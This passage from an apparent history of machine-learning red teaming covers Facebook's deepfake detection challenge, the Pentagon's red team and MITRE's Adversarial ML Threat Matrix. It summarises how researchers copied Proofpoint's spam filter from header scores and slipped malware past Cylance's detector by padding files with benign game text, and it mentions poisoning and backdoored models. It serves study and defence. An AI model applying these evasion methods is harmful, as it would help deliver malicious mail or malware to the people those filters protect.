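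Even a true 99 per cent would not be enough for a social network. Dolhansky and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in a million uploaded videos may be deepfakes. Suppose that a detector makes the right call on 99 per cent of fakes and 99 per cent of genuine videos. Out of a million uploads it would find the one fake, most likely, and flag about 10,000 genuine videos along with it. The red team therefore proposed a second measure, weighted precision:

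weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP).

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags, FP is the number of genuine videos it flags, and α is how many times higher the ratio of genuine videos to fakes is in real traffic than in the test set. In the test, 78 per cent of the videos the FaceForensics++ detector flagged were fake. With α at 100, that share falls to 3.5 per cent, and Dolhansky and colleagues thought a realistic α could be 40 million.

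Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, argued that an imperfect detector would still deter less skilled people and reduce human reviewers' workload. The deterrence is plausible, but these numbers make the reduced workload less so, unless Facebook used the detector only on videos that were suspicious for some other reason.

Part of the challenge was closer to ordinary red teaming. Before the winners' code became public, Facebook worked with researchers from Oxford, Singapore and Munich who tried to trick the models into missing fakes and flagging genuine videos. In his slides, Canton lists the attacks for a risk-a-thon on deepfake detectors: unfamiliar generation methods, adversarial noise, scarves and make-up, and faces with burns or vitiligo. An attacker can exploit a detector that fails on unusual skin, and the same failure may lead Facebook to flag genuine videos of people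 with vitiligo as fakes.

### Misuse of tools that work

Canton Ferrer distinguished "abuses" from "misuses" of AI. In an abuse, someone forces a system into a calculated mistake. His examples were mostly evasion and poisoning attacks from the research literature. In a misuse, the system works properly and someone uses it to do harm. His examples included StyleGAN, a program that generates photographs of people who don't exist, and three such faces used as profile pictures for fake social media accounts.

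Security red teams before 2022 studied more than attacks on models. Facebook's team also asked what people could do with generative tools, and it built more than 100,000 deepfakes, partly to find out what a detector would face. It found that the encoder-decoder method handled varied lighting best but had trouble with glasses and extreme poses, while StyleGAN produced the worst videos, with eyes that wandered in different directions. A member of the public could make a convincing fake with free software and a consumer graphics card.

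Still, the challenge measured how well detectors recognised fakes, and hardly at all how well the fakes deceived people, so it fell short of a capability evaluation as described in the first section. Dolhansky and colleagues planned a large study of how viewers perceived the videos' quality, which would have come closer. In June 2020 they described it as ongoing but delayed, partly by the pandemic. Other people had also invented the tools, which were already in circulation, so the findings could guide Facebook's defences but not a decision about whether to release a model.

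A broad mandate like this may be one reason the name "AI red team" meant different things at different companies. AI Village's *DEFCON 30 Saturday Schedule* (2022) announced a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON that counted Facebook among half a dozen companies with AI red teams and noted little agreement on what such a team does.

### The Pentagon's red team

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the office in charge of spreading AI through the US armed forces. In July 2021 Wired reported that JAIC had a machine-learning red team to probe pretrained models before military units used them. A pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained, saves the user time and data, but the user usually can't check what went into the training, so the model could contain a backdoor. An adversary can also practise attacks on a public model, as in Microsoft's edge-device exercise.

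Wired called the red team the Test and Evaluation Group, which suggests that it was part of the JAIC's existing testing staff, or another name for it. In 2020 the JAIC had said that this staff tested every AI product at the centre under operational conditions and "against realistic threats". It said the staff had also bought software that ran suppliers' models on representative data and helped them recommend which ones to field. The JAIC mentioned accuracy and ethics in this description, but not adversarial attacks.

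The centre also bought tests from outside suppliers. In February 2021 it asked for bids on agreements worth up to 249 million dollars in total, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The JAIC later announced that 79 suppliers had won them. The agreements covered about fifteen services, including "Adversarial AI testing", data preparation, human-factors tests and project management.

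Other evidence from the autumn of 2021 makes the red team look small or very new. In October, Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the JAIC, gave a public talk. Her slides, *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021), put adversarial testing and red teaming under research. She listed MITRE and the military research agency DARPA as the organisations doing it, but not the JAIC, which she did list for several other kinds of testing.

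A month earlier, the Air Force intelligence officer Rena DeHenre had published an article urging the Pentagon to create an AI red team, as if it had none. DeHenre (2021) wanted one central team to attack the department's algorithms and recommend fixes. She wrote that the team could hire outside experts at first, but that the department should eventually use its own staff because some parts of warfare should not go to contractors. Defense One (2021) reported that when she came back from a fellowship at MIT and asked which Air Force office defended its algorithms, she was told that no such office existed and that the job was hers.

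DeHenre may not have heard of the JAIC's team, or may not have thought that checking models before their release amounted to the standing force she had in mind. It is even harder to judge what the team achieved. Neither the JAIC's announcements nor Pinelis's slides identify a model that the red team attacked, the methods it used, how often it succeeded, or whether any model stayed out of service as a result. Secrecy could explain the missing details, and would be reasonable because a list of weaknesses in military models would help an enemy, but the team could also have found nothing or barely started.

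More is public about the Pentagon's tools. The JAIC's work passed to a new Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022, and *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022) presented that office's test kit. The kit included Armory, a DARPA-funded platform that runs known adversarial attacks against a model and measures how well the model and its defences withstand them. Red teaming itself was still under research. The office later announced a red-team exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested language-model chatbots for military medicine, as *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* (Fox) reports. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes SABER, a programme DARPA started to build an exemplary AI red team and equip it with tools.

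## Attacks on commercial email and malware filters

Red teams inside companies and armed forces publish little of what they find. The best-documented attacks on commercial security products in this period came from outsiders. In 2019, one pair of researchers published an attack on a commercial spam filter, and another pair published an attack on a commercial malware detector.

### Copying Proofpoint's spam filter

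Proofpoint sells email filtering to organisations. Its product included a spam engine, MLX, that scored each message. The product wrote scores into the message's header, the block of technical information that travels with an email. Customers used the header to see how the filter had judged their mail.

Will Pearce, who later headed Microsoft's AI red team, worked on the attack with Nick Landers. They used the scores as training data, since each email with a visible score gave them an input and the filter's output, which is all that model extraction needs. The *Case Studies Page* describes how they trained a copy of the filter on these pairs, searched the copy for what earned a good score, and used what they learned to write emails that the real filter also scored well. A score is more useful for this than a verdict of "spam" or "not spam" because it shows whether a change helped even when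 the email is still classified as spam.

The attack is CVE-2019-20634 in the public list of known software flaws. According to its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (30 March 2020), someone who collects scores from Proofpoint's headers can build a "copy-cat" model and use it to craft emails that score well, with the goal of delivering malicious mail.

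Proofpoint accepted that all versions of the product were affected but disputed how much it mattered. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company said that the copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of customers ran a second engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. MLX had no role in detecting viruses. These are good reasons to doubt that the copy alone would have got a campaign of malicious emails delivered, but it could still have been useful to an attacker because an interim score can influence the result.

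Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 (low). INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a Spanish listing of the same flaw, also has a score of 4.3 (medium) under an older version of the rating system. Oddly, Proofpoint's rating records a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it counts the leaked scores but not the emails that the filter might misjudge because of them.

The headers could reach an outsider when a customer's mail server returned a message sent to a nonexistent address, so Proofpoint advised customers to reject such messages earlier. Customers could also turn the header off, which the company said would not make the filter less effective. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed the case in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* and thought no particular repair was needed, because the researchers had not attacked several other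 parts of the detection system.

According to the *Case Studies Page*, the pair evaded the live system, but neither that account nor the two official ones gives the number of emails that got through. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can copy part of a commercial filter from its outputs, but weaker evidence that they can defeat the whole product.

### The weakness in Cylance's malware detector

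Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that relied mainly on a neural network. Older products compare files with signatures, which are descriptions of known malware. A trained model can in principle recognise malware that nobody has seen before, which was the product's main selling point.

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, wanted to test the idea of a "pure AI" defence. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that they chose Cylance because it was well respected and easy to download. The analysis, the attack and the write-up took about a week. In *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which Skylight Cyber published on 18 July 2019, the two described themselves as "not AI experts".

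The detector extracted about 7,000 features from each program and combined them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The model ran on the customer's computer, so anyone with the product could study it and score files with it as often as they liked without Cylance noticing. This was far more access than Pearce and Landers had.

Many of the features only recorded whether a file contained certain text. Text typical of one popular online game counted so heavily as a sign of harmlessness that it could outweigh nearly everything else. Malware is usually difficult to alter without breaking it, but an attacker could add this text without affecting what the program did. In Skylight's first trial, the score of a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, rose from −852 to 999.

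In a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, Ashkenazy called this a "world-first" attack of its kind on a security company's machine learning. Raff and colleagues consider it a rediscovery of the spammer's padding trick, the "good word" attack that Lowd and Meek described in 2005. The principle is the same, but Skylight demonstrated it on a current product, built around a neural network, that companies relied on.

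The *Case Studies Page* gives a different explanation of why the attack worked. Cylance had a second mechanism that could overrule the main model for programs similar to those on a list of exceptions, and according to the page, this mechanism let the altered malware through. Skylight says its two researchers considered imitating a program on the list but decided that it was too hard. They used the list only as a clue to whose text the main model might favour. If Skylight is right, deleting the exceptions would not have fixed the problem.

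### How many files got through

The published success rates range from 50 to 100 per cent. Two of them come from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which collects and publishes reports of software vulnerabilities. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gave both the rate reported for the attack and the result of Cylance's internal testing. SecurityWeek reported another figure for Skylight's larger test.

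| Where the figure comes from | Malicious files tested | Share that passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight, most common malware of May 2019 | 10 | 100% |
| Skylight, larger test with the text added more than once | 384 | 88.54% |
| SecurityWeek, on the larger test | 384 | over 83% |
| CERT/CC, on the reported attack | not given | about 85% |
| Cylance's internal test, as CERT/CC reported it | not given | 50% |

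Skylight's 88.54 per cent is 340 of the 384 files. The lower figures of 83 and 85 per cent may be for a simpler version of the attack, in which the researchers added the text only once. Cylance's 50 per cent is harder to compare because CERT/CC did not describe the files or the method behind it. But even a 50 per cent success rate is bad for a detector that attackers can install themselves, because they can test their files before an attack and use only those that pass.

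BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the weakness within three days but denied that it was a "universal bypass". The company said that the technique got past one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Skylight's results partly support this, since 44 of the 384 files still failed to pass. However, when the researchers ran some of their altered programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance, none of the other components stopped them.

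### The repair

Cylance added checks for tampering to the software that reads features from a file, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. By 21 July, the company had fixed the version that scored files on its own servers, and it sent the update to customers' computers over the following days.

This went further than Ashkenazy had feared. He had told SearchSecurity that a quick block on the particular text would be easy to defeat, and that a proper fix would require choosing features differently, retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. He thought this was possible but would take much more work than sending out a new virus signature.

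Cylance then asked a testing company, SE Labs, to try Skylight's technique and some others on the new version. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the updated model detected every altered file, though the post does not give the number of files. In the same month, Skylight reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition and that it could not check the business edition. The two reports are compatible because SE Labs tested the business edition.

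CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text and make similar attacks take more work, but it doubted that the patch had removed the underlying weakness. It wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from attacks on similar networks that recognise faces and road scenes, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

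Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing, because its two researchers "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". CERT/CC did treat it as one, and published a note and listed Cylance as an affected vendor. On 2 August, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, passed the warning on in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). CERT/CC's note gives no CVE number for the attack, whereas the Proofpoint attack has one.

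### A vulnerability note for a whole class of models

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a note about neural networks trained by gradient descent, rather than about a specific product. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence what such a model classifies can force it to make arbitrary misclassifications. Doing so took anywhere from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary machines.

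The note's formal statement follows the pattern of the one in the first section but gives no number for the limit. The altered input only has to be less than some arbitrary distance from the original, and the attacker can also choose which wrong category the model assigns it to.

The word "arbitrary" makes this claim either too strong or too weak. If it means every input and every distance, however small, then the linear filter from the first section is a counterexample. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.02 instead of 0.05, her email's score of 0.3 falls by at most 0.2, and the filter still blocks it. If the claim only requires some input to be vulnerable, it holds for any classifier of continuous inputs with at least two categories, because there are always inputs right next to the boundary. A useful claim between these two is that, for typical inputs, changes small enough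 for people to overlook are often sufficient. Experiments, mostly with images and sound, have shown this, but it doesn't follow from the use of gradient descent alone. The linear filter would be just as easy to attack if someone had chosen its weights by hand.

The note also did not fit well in a system built to track single bugs, where a normal entry names a product, the affected versions, the responsible vendor and the update that fixes the problem. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note described no specific instance of the flaw, and it pointed out that companies tend not to disclose which learning algorithms they use. It knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended training on adversarial examples and surrounding the model with other defences.

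Severity was also hard to score, because the same flaw might be a nuisance in one system and fatal in another, so a single number would mean little. CERT/CC's examples included a speech recogniser that transcribes words the attacker chose and a Tesla that changes lanes because of stickers on the road. The note's severity fields contain zeros and "not defined", so a security team that sorts vulnerabilities by score would find the note at the bottom.

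The Proofpoint flaw got a CVE number more easily because it was in a specific place, a header that exposed the scores and that customers could turn off. NVD still had to classify it as a type of programming mistake and chose "Incorrect Comparison", which doesn't describe a filter that reveals enough to let someone copy it very well. Microsoft's bug bar avoided some of these difficulties because it didn't have to fit a public register.

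### The evasion competition

Contests also tested detectors, with the organisers' consent and many attackers at once. Microsoft hosted an annual Machine Learning Evasion Competition so that security professionals could practise attacking and defending AI systems in a realistic setting. At the end of 2021, it reported record participation, with twice as many participants and techniques as the year before. Microsoft gave no absolute numbers, and such growth mostly measures interest and doesn't show whether the detectors had become easier or harder to evade.

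The 2021 competition included a challenge on phishing, in which a website imitates a real one to steal passwords. The entries later became part of the evidence in a debate about whether criminals use adversarial machine learning at all.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that research had drifted from practice. Many papers presented powerful algorithmic attacks or defences against them, while actual attackers used simple tactics. The six co-authors included Hyrum Anderson, who had left Microsoft for the AI security company Robust Intelligence, and researchers from Norton and Meta, so several worked at companies that criminals attack every day. The paper grew out of a research seminar in July 2022 that opened with Grosse's survey of practitioners.

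*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that lists of known phishing sites can't keep up with new ones, so some security companies began to use models that check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's website. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages that evaded such models. These are evidently the same 100 that Vassilev and colleagues describe, whose makers had used crude tricks such as cropping images.

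The sample supports the claim that simple tactics are common and work well enough to be worth using. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more advanced. The pages came from cases where a commercial detector was unsure. A successful gradient attack would tend to leave the detector confidently wrong, so it might never have entered the sample. The changes made by such an attack can also be too small to see in a screenshot. One hundred pages from one detector can't show how often either kind of attack happens.

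Later work in the neighbouring field of network intrusion detection, where systems look for signs of a break-in in computer traffic, has not found real attackers using gradients either. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) drew on Apruzzese and colleagues for the same general view, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reported no concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade such a system in the real world. The reasons given in the 2026 paper are that outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the detectors aren't designed to answer their queries, and the features of network traffic depend on each other, so an attacker can't freely change one at a time.

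These reasons apply less well to antivirus software. Skylight's two researchers had a complete copy of Cylance's model on their own computer and could have tried a gradient attack, but they didn't need one. They read the code, guessed which text the model favoured, and added that text to a file. Their attack is one of the best known on a commercial machine-learning product, and it is a good example of what Apruzzese and colleagues meant.

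It is an equally good example of the reply that simple attacks exploit the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes, about its own gradient attack on a malware detector, that trial and error can also find the changes a gradient would point to. A criminal without gradients could follow nearly the same procedure, choosing changes at random and keeping the best ones. The search would probably take more attempts, but someone with a private copy of the detector can easily make them.

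Both sides can accept all of this evidence and still disagree, mainly about which defences deserve the effort. A defence that withstands tiny computed changes to an image may do nothing against a phisher who crops the logo, because the phisher can make a change of any size as long as the victim still believes the page. If real attackers work this way, testers should spend more time on crude changes and less on the limit e from the first section.

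Raff and colleagues put the question of effort into numbers. Suppose that a model has accuracy A, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack succeeds. A robust model treats attacks like any other input but loses z in accuracy. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models do equally well when

z = A × p.

For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks in 1 per cent of cases, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is therefore worth having only if it is at least 94.05 per cent accurate, before counting the cost of the extra training. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. If an attack costs ten times as much, the minimum accuracy falls to about 86 per cent.

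On this basis, Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models and recommend cheaper measures, such as restricting what a model reveals and auditing who uses it. They make an exception for products like Cylance's, where attackers can study their own copy of the model. Restricting queries doesn't help in that case, and a more robust model is one of the few remaining defences.

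## The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of known ways to attack machine-learning systems. They wrote it mainly for security analysts, who watch a company's computers for signs of an attack, and gave it the same layout as ATT&CK because many analysts already used ATT&CK.

### How ATT&CK organises attacks

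MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for a research project called FMX, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The project tried to use data recorded by the Windows computers on a network to detect intruders who had already broken in. The researchers needed a list of what intruders do, partly to test their sensors and partly so that the people playing attackers and defenders would use the same words.

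In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For instance, "initial access" is a tactic that an intruder can achieve by phishing or logging in with a stolen password. Each tactic is a column of the table and each technique is a cell. An analyst can describe an intrusion as a series of cells, then ask whether her own company would have noticed each step. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) say in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the entries are based on "real-world observations". They also meant their paper to guide people building similar catalogues for other kinds of technology.

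Microsoft's stated reason for copying ATT&CK's format was that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cited a survey from that month in which more than 80 per cent of companies used ATT&CK in their security work. Blake Strom, the first author of the ATT&CK paper, is also listed among Microsoft's contributors to the new matrix.

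The 11 other organisations were Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC. MITRE's list of contributors to the project has 43 names. Twenty-one were from Microsoft, including Siva Kumar, Anderson and Pearce from its red-teaming effort, and four were from MITRE. The matrix was therefore largely the work of people who had already carried out or catalogued such attacks.

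### The seven columns

MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), a draft from six days before the release, has these columns, in this order:

| Tactic | The attacker's aim | Typical techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the model | Read papers, blogs and code repositories; gather similar datasets; replicate the model |
| Initial access | Get into the system | Use a valid account; send phishing emails; supply a pretrained model with a backdoor |
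| Execution | Run something harmful | Get the victim to load an unsafe model; call functions of the operating system |
| Persistence | Keep the access | Load an unsafe model; change account permissions; hide code in a cloud image |
| Defense evasion | Make the model err | Offline or online evasion; data poisoning; model poisoning |
| Exfiltration | Take information out | Membership inference; model inversion; model stealing; copying files from insecure storage |
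| Impact | Do damage | Defacement; denial of service; theft of intellectual property; encrypting data for ransom |

A model can be "unsafe" in the execution column because of how developers store it. Python, the language of most machine-learning software, has a file format called pickle that can contain instructions as well as data. Instructions that an attacker hides in a model saved this way run when someone opens the file, regardless of what the model predicts.

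Techniques specific to machine learning appear in orange in the matrix. Techniques in white, such as phishing and the use of valid accounts, come straight from ATT&CK and work on any computer system. The headings also differ slightly in meaning from ATT&CK's. "Persistence" in ATT&CK means staying in a company's network, while in the matrix it means staying in the machine-learning part of that network. The fifth heading in the draft was still ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion", but *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real*, a TechTalks article about the published table, calls a column "model evasion", which describes the contents better.

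The matrix leaves out some of ATT&CK's tactics. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Tactics* lists credential access (stealing passwords), lateral movement (moving from one computer to another) and command and control (sending orders to hijacked machines), but the matrix has no column for any of them. The omission of lateral movement is a little surprising because Microsoft named it in the announcement as something attackers combine with attacks on models.

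### How to read it

An exercise by MITRE's own AI red team shows how the table works. The team attacked a commercial facial identification service and tried to make it misidentify someone as a person the team had chosen. The *Case Studies Page* describes the steps in words, and the cells below are one reasonable way to place them.

| Step | Column | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information about the service's model | Reconnaissance | ML model discovery |
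| Log in and find the list of people it can identify | Initial access | Valid accounts |
| Train a stand-in model on public data | Reconnaissance | Gathering datasets; model replication |
| Design a patch that tricks the stand-in | Defense evasion | Offline evasion |
| Send the service images that show the patch | Defense evasion | Online evasion |
| The service names the wrong person | Impact | ML model integrity attack |

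A patch is a pattern that someone can print and hold or wear in front of a camera. It may appear tilted, small or poorly lit, so a patch designed for one photograph would probably fail in others. The team therefore searched for a patch that worked well on average across many such changes.

The steps return to the first column after the second. The columns list intruders' aims in roughly the order they pursue them, but a real attack can jump between them. Some techniques also fit in more than one column. Model stealing appears under both reconnaissance and exfiltration, since a stolen model can be a means of attack or the attacker's goal. Poisoning is in the evasion column, although it happens during training, before there is a trained model to evade.

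An analyst at a company with a similar service could use the second row to ask who can see the list of enrolled people, or the fifth to ask whether anyone would notice odd images arriving through the API. She couldn't tell from the entry how likely the attack was to succeed, because it omits the number of attempts and the name of the service.

### What counted as an attack

Microsoft said that it and MITRE had "vetted" the listed behaviour as effective against production systems, meaning systems in actual use. The *Case Studies Page* set three conditions for anyone who wanted to submit a new case:

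1. The attack exploits a vulnerability that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system. These are the traditional goals of computer security: secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with the system, and it keeps running.
2. The target is a production, commercial system.
3. The person who submits the case has permission to share it or has published the research.

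The project launched with seven cases, including the exercise above, Microsoft's two red-team exercises and the attack on Proofpoint's spam filter. The table also lists membership inference, model inversion and pretrained models with backdoors, but none of the seven cases involves them, so readers had to take Microsoft's and MITRE's word that these techniques worked on production systems.

The other three cases came from outside the red teams. One was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot built to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay trained on its conversations, so every user could influence what it learned. According to the *Case Studies Page*, ordinary Twitter users coordinated to exploit this in 2016 until Tay wrote offensive messages. They needed no technical skill or special access. The entry doesn't give the number of people involved or the share of the offensive messages that came from training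 on their conversations.

The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix describes the users' intention as "defacing" Tay and lists "defacement" as a technique under impact. Security analysts normally use this word for vandalism of websites. Using it for Tay means treating an offensive chatbot as damaged company property, though someone who received Tay's messages might have described the harm differently.

In the ClearviewAI case, the facial recognition company kept its source code behind a password, but a configuration mistake let anyone register an account. Security researcher Mossab Hussein registered one and found working credentials, copies of the company's applications, keys to cloud storage with 70,000 video samples, and tokens for its internal chat. The case involved no attack on a model, and the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix places it in a single white cell, "valid accounts". The matrix recommends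 ordinary precautions, such as giving each account as few permissions as possible and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

This case is useful to include because it shows that a company can lose its models and data through a mistake that has nothing to do with machine learning. The entry also claims that access to the training data would let an attacker cause any misclassification. The facts it gives don't support this, because they don't establish that the videos were training data or that an intruder could have changed them.

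### GPT-2

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, beginning with smaller versions. The company worried that people might use it to impersonate others or to produce misleading news, fake social media posts and spam, according to PromptRiskDB's *GPT-2 Model Replication*, which reproduces a later version of the catalogue's entry. Before OpenAI released the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, researchers at Brown University trained and published their own model to match it.

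According to the *Case Studies Page*, they read OpenAI's public documentation and collected text similar to GPT-2's training data. They then changed the objective function (the measure of error that training reduces) of Grover, a publicly available language model, to match GPT-2's. Finally, they trained the modified model on the collected text, keeping Grover's original settings.

The researchers did not break into anything, and the entry mentions no queries to any OpenAI model. Most scientists would call this replication in the usual sense, where one group repeats a method another has published. The catalogue also uses the term "replication", but it refers to "the attacker" and compares the result to the copy of Proofpoint's filter, which had served as practice for an attack. The matrix itself classifies gathering similar datasets to reproduce a private model as intellectual property theft.

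It is hard to see how the case met the admission rule. OpenAI had not yet released the largest GPT-2 when the researchers copied it, so the model was neither in production nor on sale. It is also unclear what vulnerability they exploited. An earlier draft of the *Case Studies Page*, from 16 October, listed model replication as a vulnerability, so the case met that condition by definition. A week later, the page had confidentiality, integrity and availability instead of a list of vulnerabilities.

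One could defend the entry by arguing that the copy compromised confidentiality, because OpenAI had withheld the model so that outsiders could not use it, and the copy gave them something very similar. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what the copy could do. If the copy wrote much worse text than the original, withholding the model still had an effect.

The 2020 entry contains almost no information about how well the copy of GPT-2 performed. It calls GPT-2 "powerful" and describes a replicated model as "functionally equivalent" to the original but generally of "lower fidelity". The last two phrases define replication in general and are not measurements of this copy. The entry includes no sample of the copy's writing, no test score and no comparison with OpenAI's model, and it mentions no experiment on whether readers could tell the copy's articles from real ones.

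The 29 September and 16 October drafts of MITRE (2020) said that OpenAI had called the model "too dangerous to release". The phrase was gone by 23 October, perhaps because the quotation could not be traced to OpenAI or seemed too dramatic. Cutting it also removed the only hint that the copy might matter to anyone except the model's original owner. The later version of the entry explains OpenAI's worries about misuse, but those worries are not evidence that the model would help people misuse it.

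Readers with different jobs would want different information from this case. A security officer at OpenAI would ask how outsiders had reproduced the model and which details the company could have kept to itself. The entry covers the first question quite well. Someone responsible for stopping spam or fake news would ask how convincing the copy's text was, what it cost to produce, and whether it gave spammers much that the smaller released versions did not. The matrix has no column for these questions about capability and uplift. The harms under "impact" are all to the system or its owner (theft, downtime, encrypted files or lost confidence), not to the people who would receive the spam.

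The attack closest to misuse is again reprogramming a model for a task its owner never intended. The introduction to MITRE's September draft defines it along with eight other kinds of attack, but the matrix doesn't include it. The authors listed only what they considered known attacks, so they may not have had a real case of reprogramming.

The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix was meant to help defenders protect their systems, and none of this makes it bad at that job. But its GPT-2 entry is not evidence that the matrix examined the dangers of a language model.

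### Who the attackers were

ATT&CK records what intruders have done to real victims. The matrix could rely much less on real intrusions because few such attacks on models were known. Tay is the only one of the seven original cases in which the attackers clearly meant harm. The target company's own staff, MITRE, academics or security researchers carried out the other six.

By early December the project had added four cases, including the attack on Cylance's malware detector. In another, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model to imitate commercial translation services, using the services' public output. They used the model to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran swap words, drop sentences or produce vulgar text.

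Two of the additions involved someone other than researchers. McAfee found that somebody had used a program that rewrites code to generate many variants of a piece of ransomware, then uploaded them to a site where security companies share suspicious files. Several companies' products began to classify the variants as that ransomware, even though most of the variants wouldn't run. Nobody seems to have identified the person or the motive. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported that criminals had animated photographs of their victims, adding blinking eyes, and fed the video to a face recognition system through a fake camera app. This let them register accounts in the victims' names. The model may have recognised the face correctly, and the weak point was the phone that supplied the picture.

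The partners differed on how urgent the threat was. Microsoft reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years but gave no count. Charles Clancy, who ran MITRE's laboratories, told a MITRE interviewer that the risks of AI are often overstated and that it typically "isn't the first avenue for our adversaries". Two months later, CSET's *Hacking AI* warned that attack code had spread widely while defences struggled to keep up. Clancy and CSET can both be right, since attackers may have good tools and still find phishing easier. The case studies fit Clancy's view better than Microsoft's.

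### What analysts gained

The matrix's main benefit was putting ordinary intrusions and attacks on models in one table. Before it, an analyst describing something like the Azure exercise had to look up the stolen login in ATT&CK and the adversarial examples in academic papers. Pin-Yu Chen, IBM's contributor, told TechTalks that looking at either side alone gives an incomplete picture of a system's security. Jonathan Spring of the Software Engineering Institute told Dark Reading that a company using a model it did not build can still watch for people probing it, without knowing much about how the model works.

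The vocabulary of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix was not fully settled. Replication meant producing a rougher copy of a model, while stealing or extraction meant producing one about as good as the original. But no threshold separated the two, and in the draft matrix both could mean reproducing a model's functions through its API. Less than a week before the release, the draft's description of "defacement" repeated the text of the entry on evasion attacks word for word, and six other entries contained only the word "stub" or "stubs". Two careful analysts could easily file the same incident under different cells, so counts of incidents per cell would have been unreliable.

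### What a table without numbers leaves out

Every technique in the matrix gets one cell, whether attackers use it daily or a laboratory managed it once. To decide what to protect first, a company needs at least a rough version of this sum:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The matrix doesn't include how often an attack is tried, its chance of success or the damage it would do. If a company faces 1,000 phishing emails a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success and damage of 10,000 dollars if it succeeds, its expected loss is 100,000 dollars a year. If someone also tries a patch attack on its face recognition once in ten years, with a 50 per cent chance of success and damage of a million dollars, the expected loss from that attack is 50,000 dollars a year, so phishing deserves attention first. If the patch attack comes once a year instead,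 its expected loss is 500,000 dollars and the order reverses. These figures are invented, but they show that the ranking can depend entirely on numbers an analyst would have to find elsewhere.

The project included one forecast of how common these attacks would be, and it changed when it was repeated. Microsoft quoted the research firm Gartner as predicting that, through 2022, 30 per cent of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples. In the project's introduction, MITRE left out "AI" and gave the figure as 30 per cent of cyberattacks. This is a much bigger claim, because cyberattacks include all the phishing and ransomware that has nothing to do with models.

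The matrix's creators acknowledged most of these limits. MITRE's *Things to keep in mind before you use the framework* called the matrix a "first cut attempt" and said that it "does not provide a means to prioritize the risks". Microsoft had other documents for prioritizing risks. Its bug bar ranked individual flaws, and Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning.

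They also warned that the matrix contained only "known bad", and asked readers to send in whatever was missing. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed machine-learning research at MITRE, defended this choice in an interview with MITRE, saying that people who try to imagine every possible weakness never get anywhere. His approach keeps speculation out, but a company that follows it will prepare only for attacks that somebody has already reported or demonstrated.

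The last caveat in the 2020 Adversarial ML Threat Matrix was that it did not yet prescribe definitive defences. Two were being considered for later versions: training on adversarial examples, and giving confidence scores with fewer digits so that each answer reveals less to someone copying the model.

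## MITRE ATLAS

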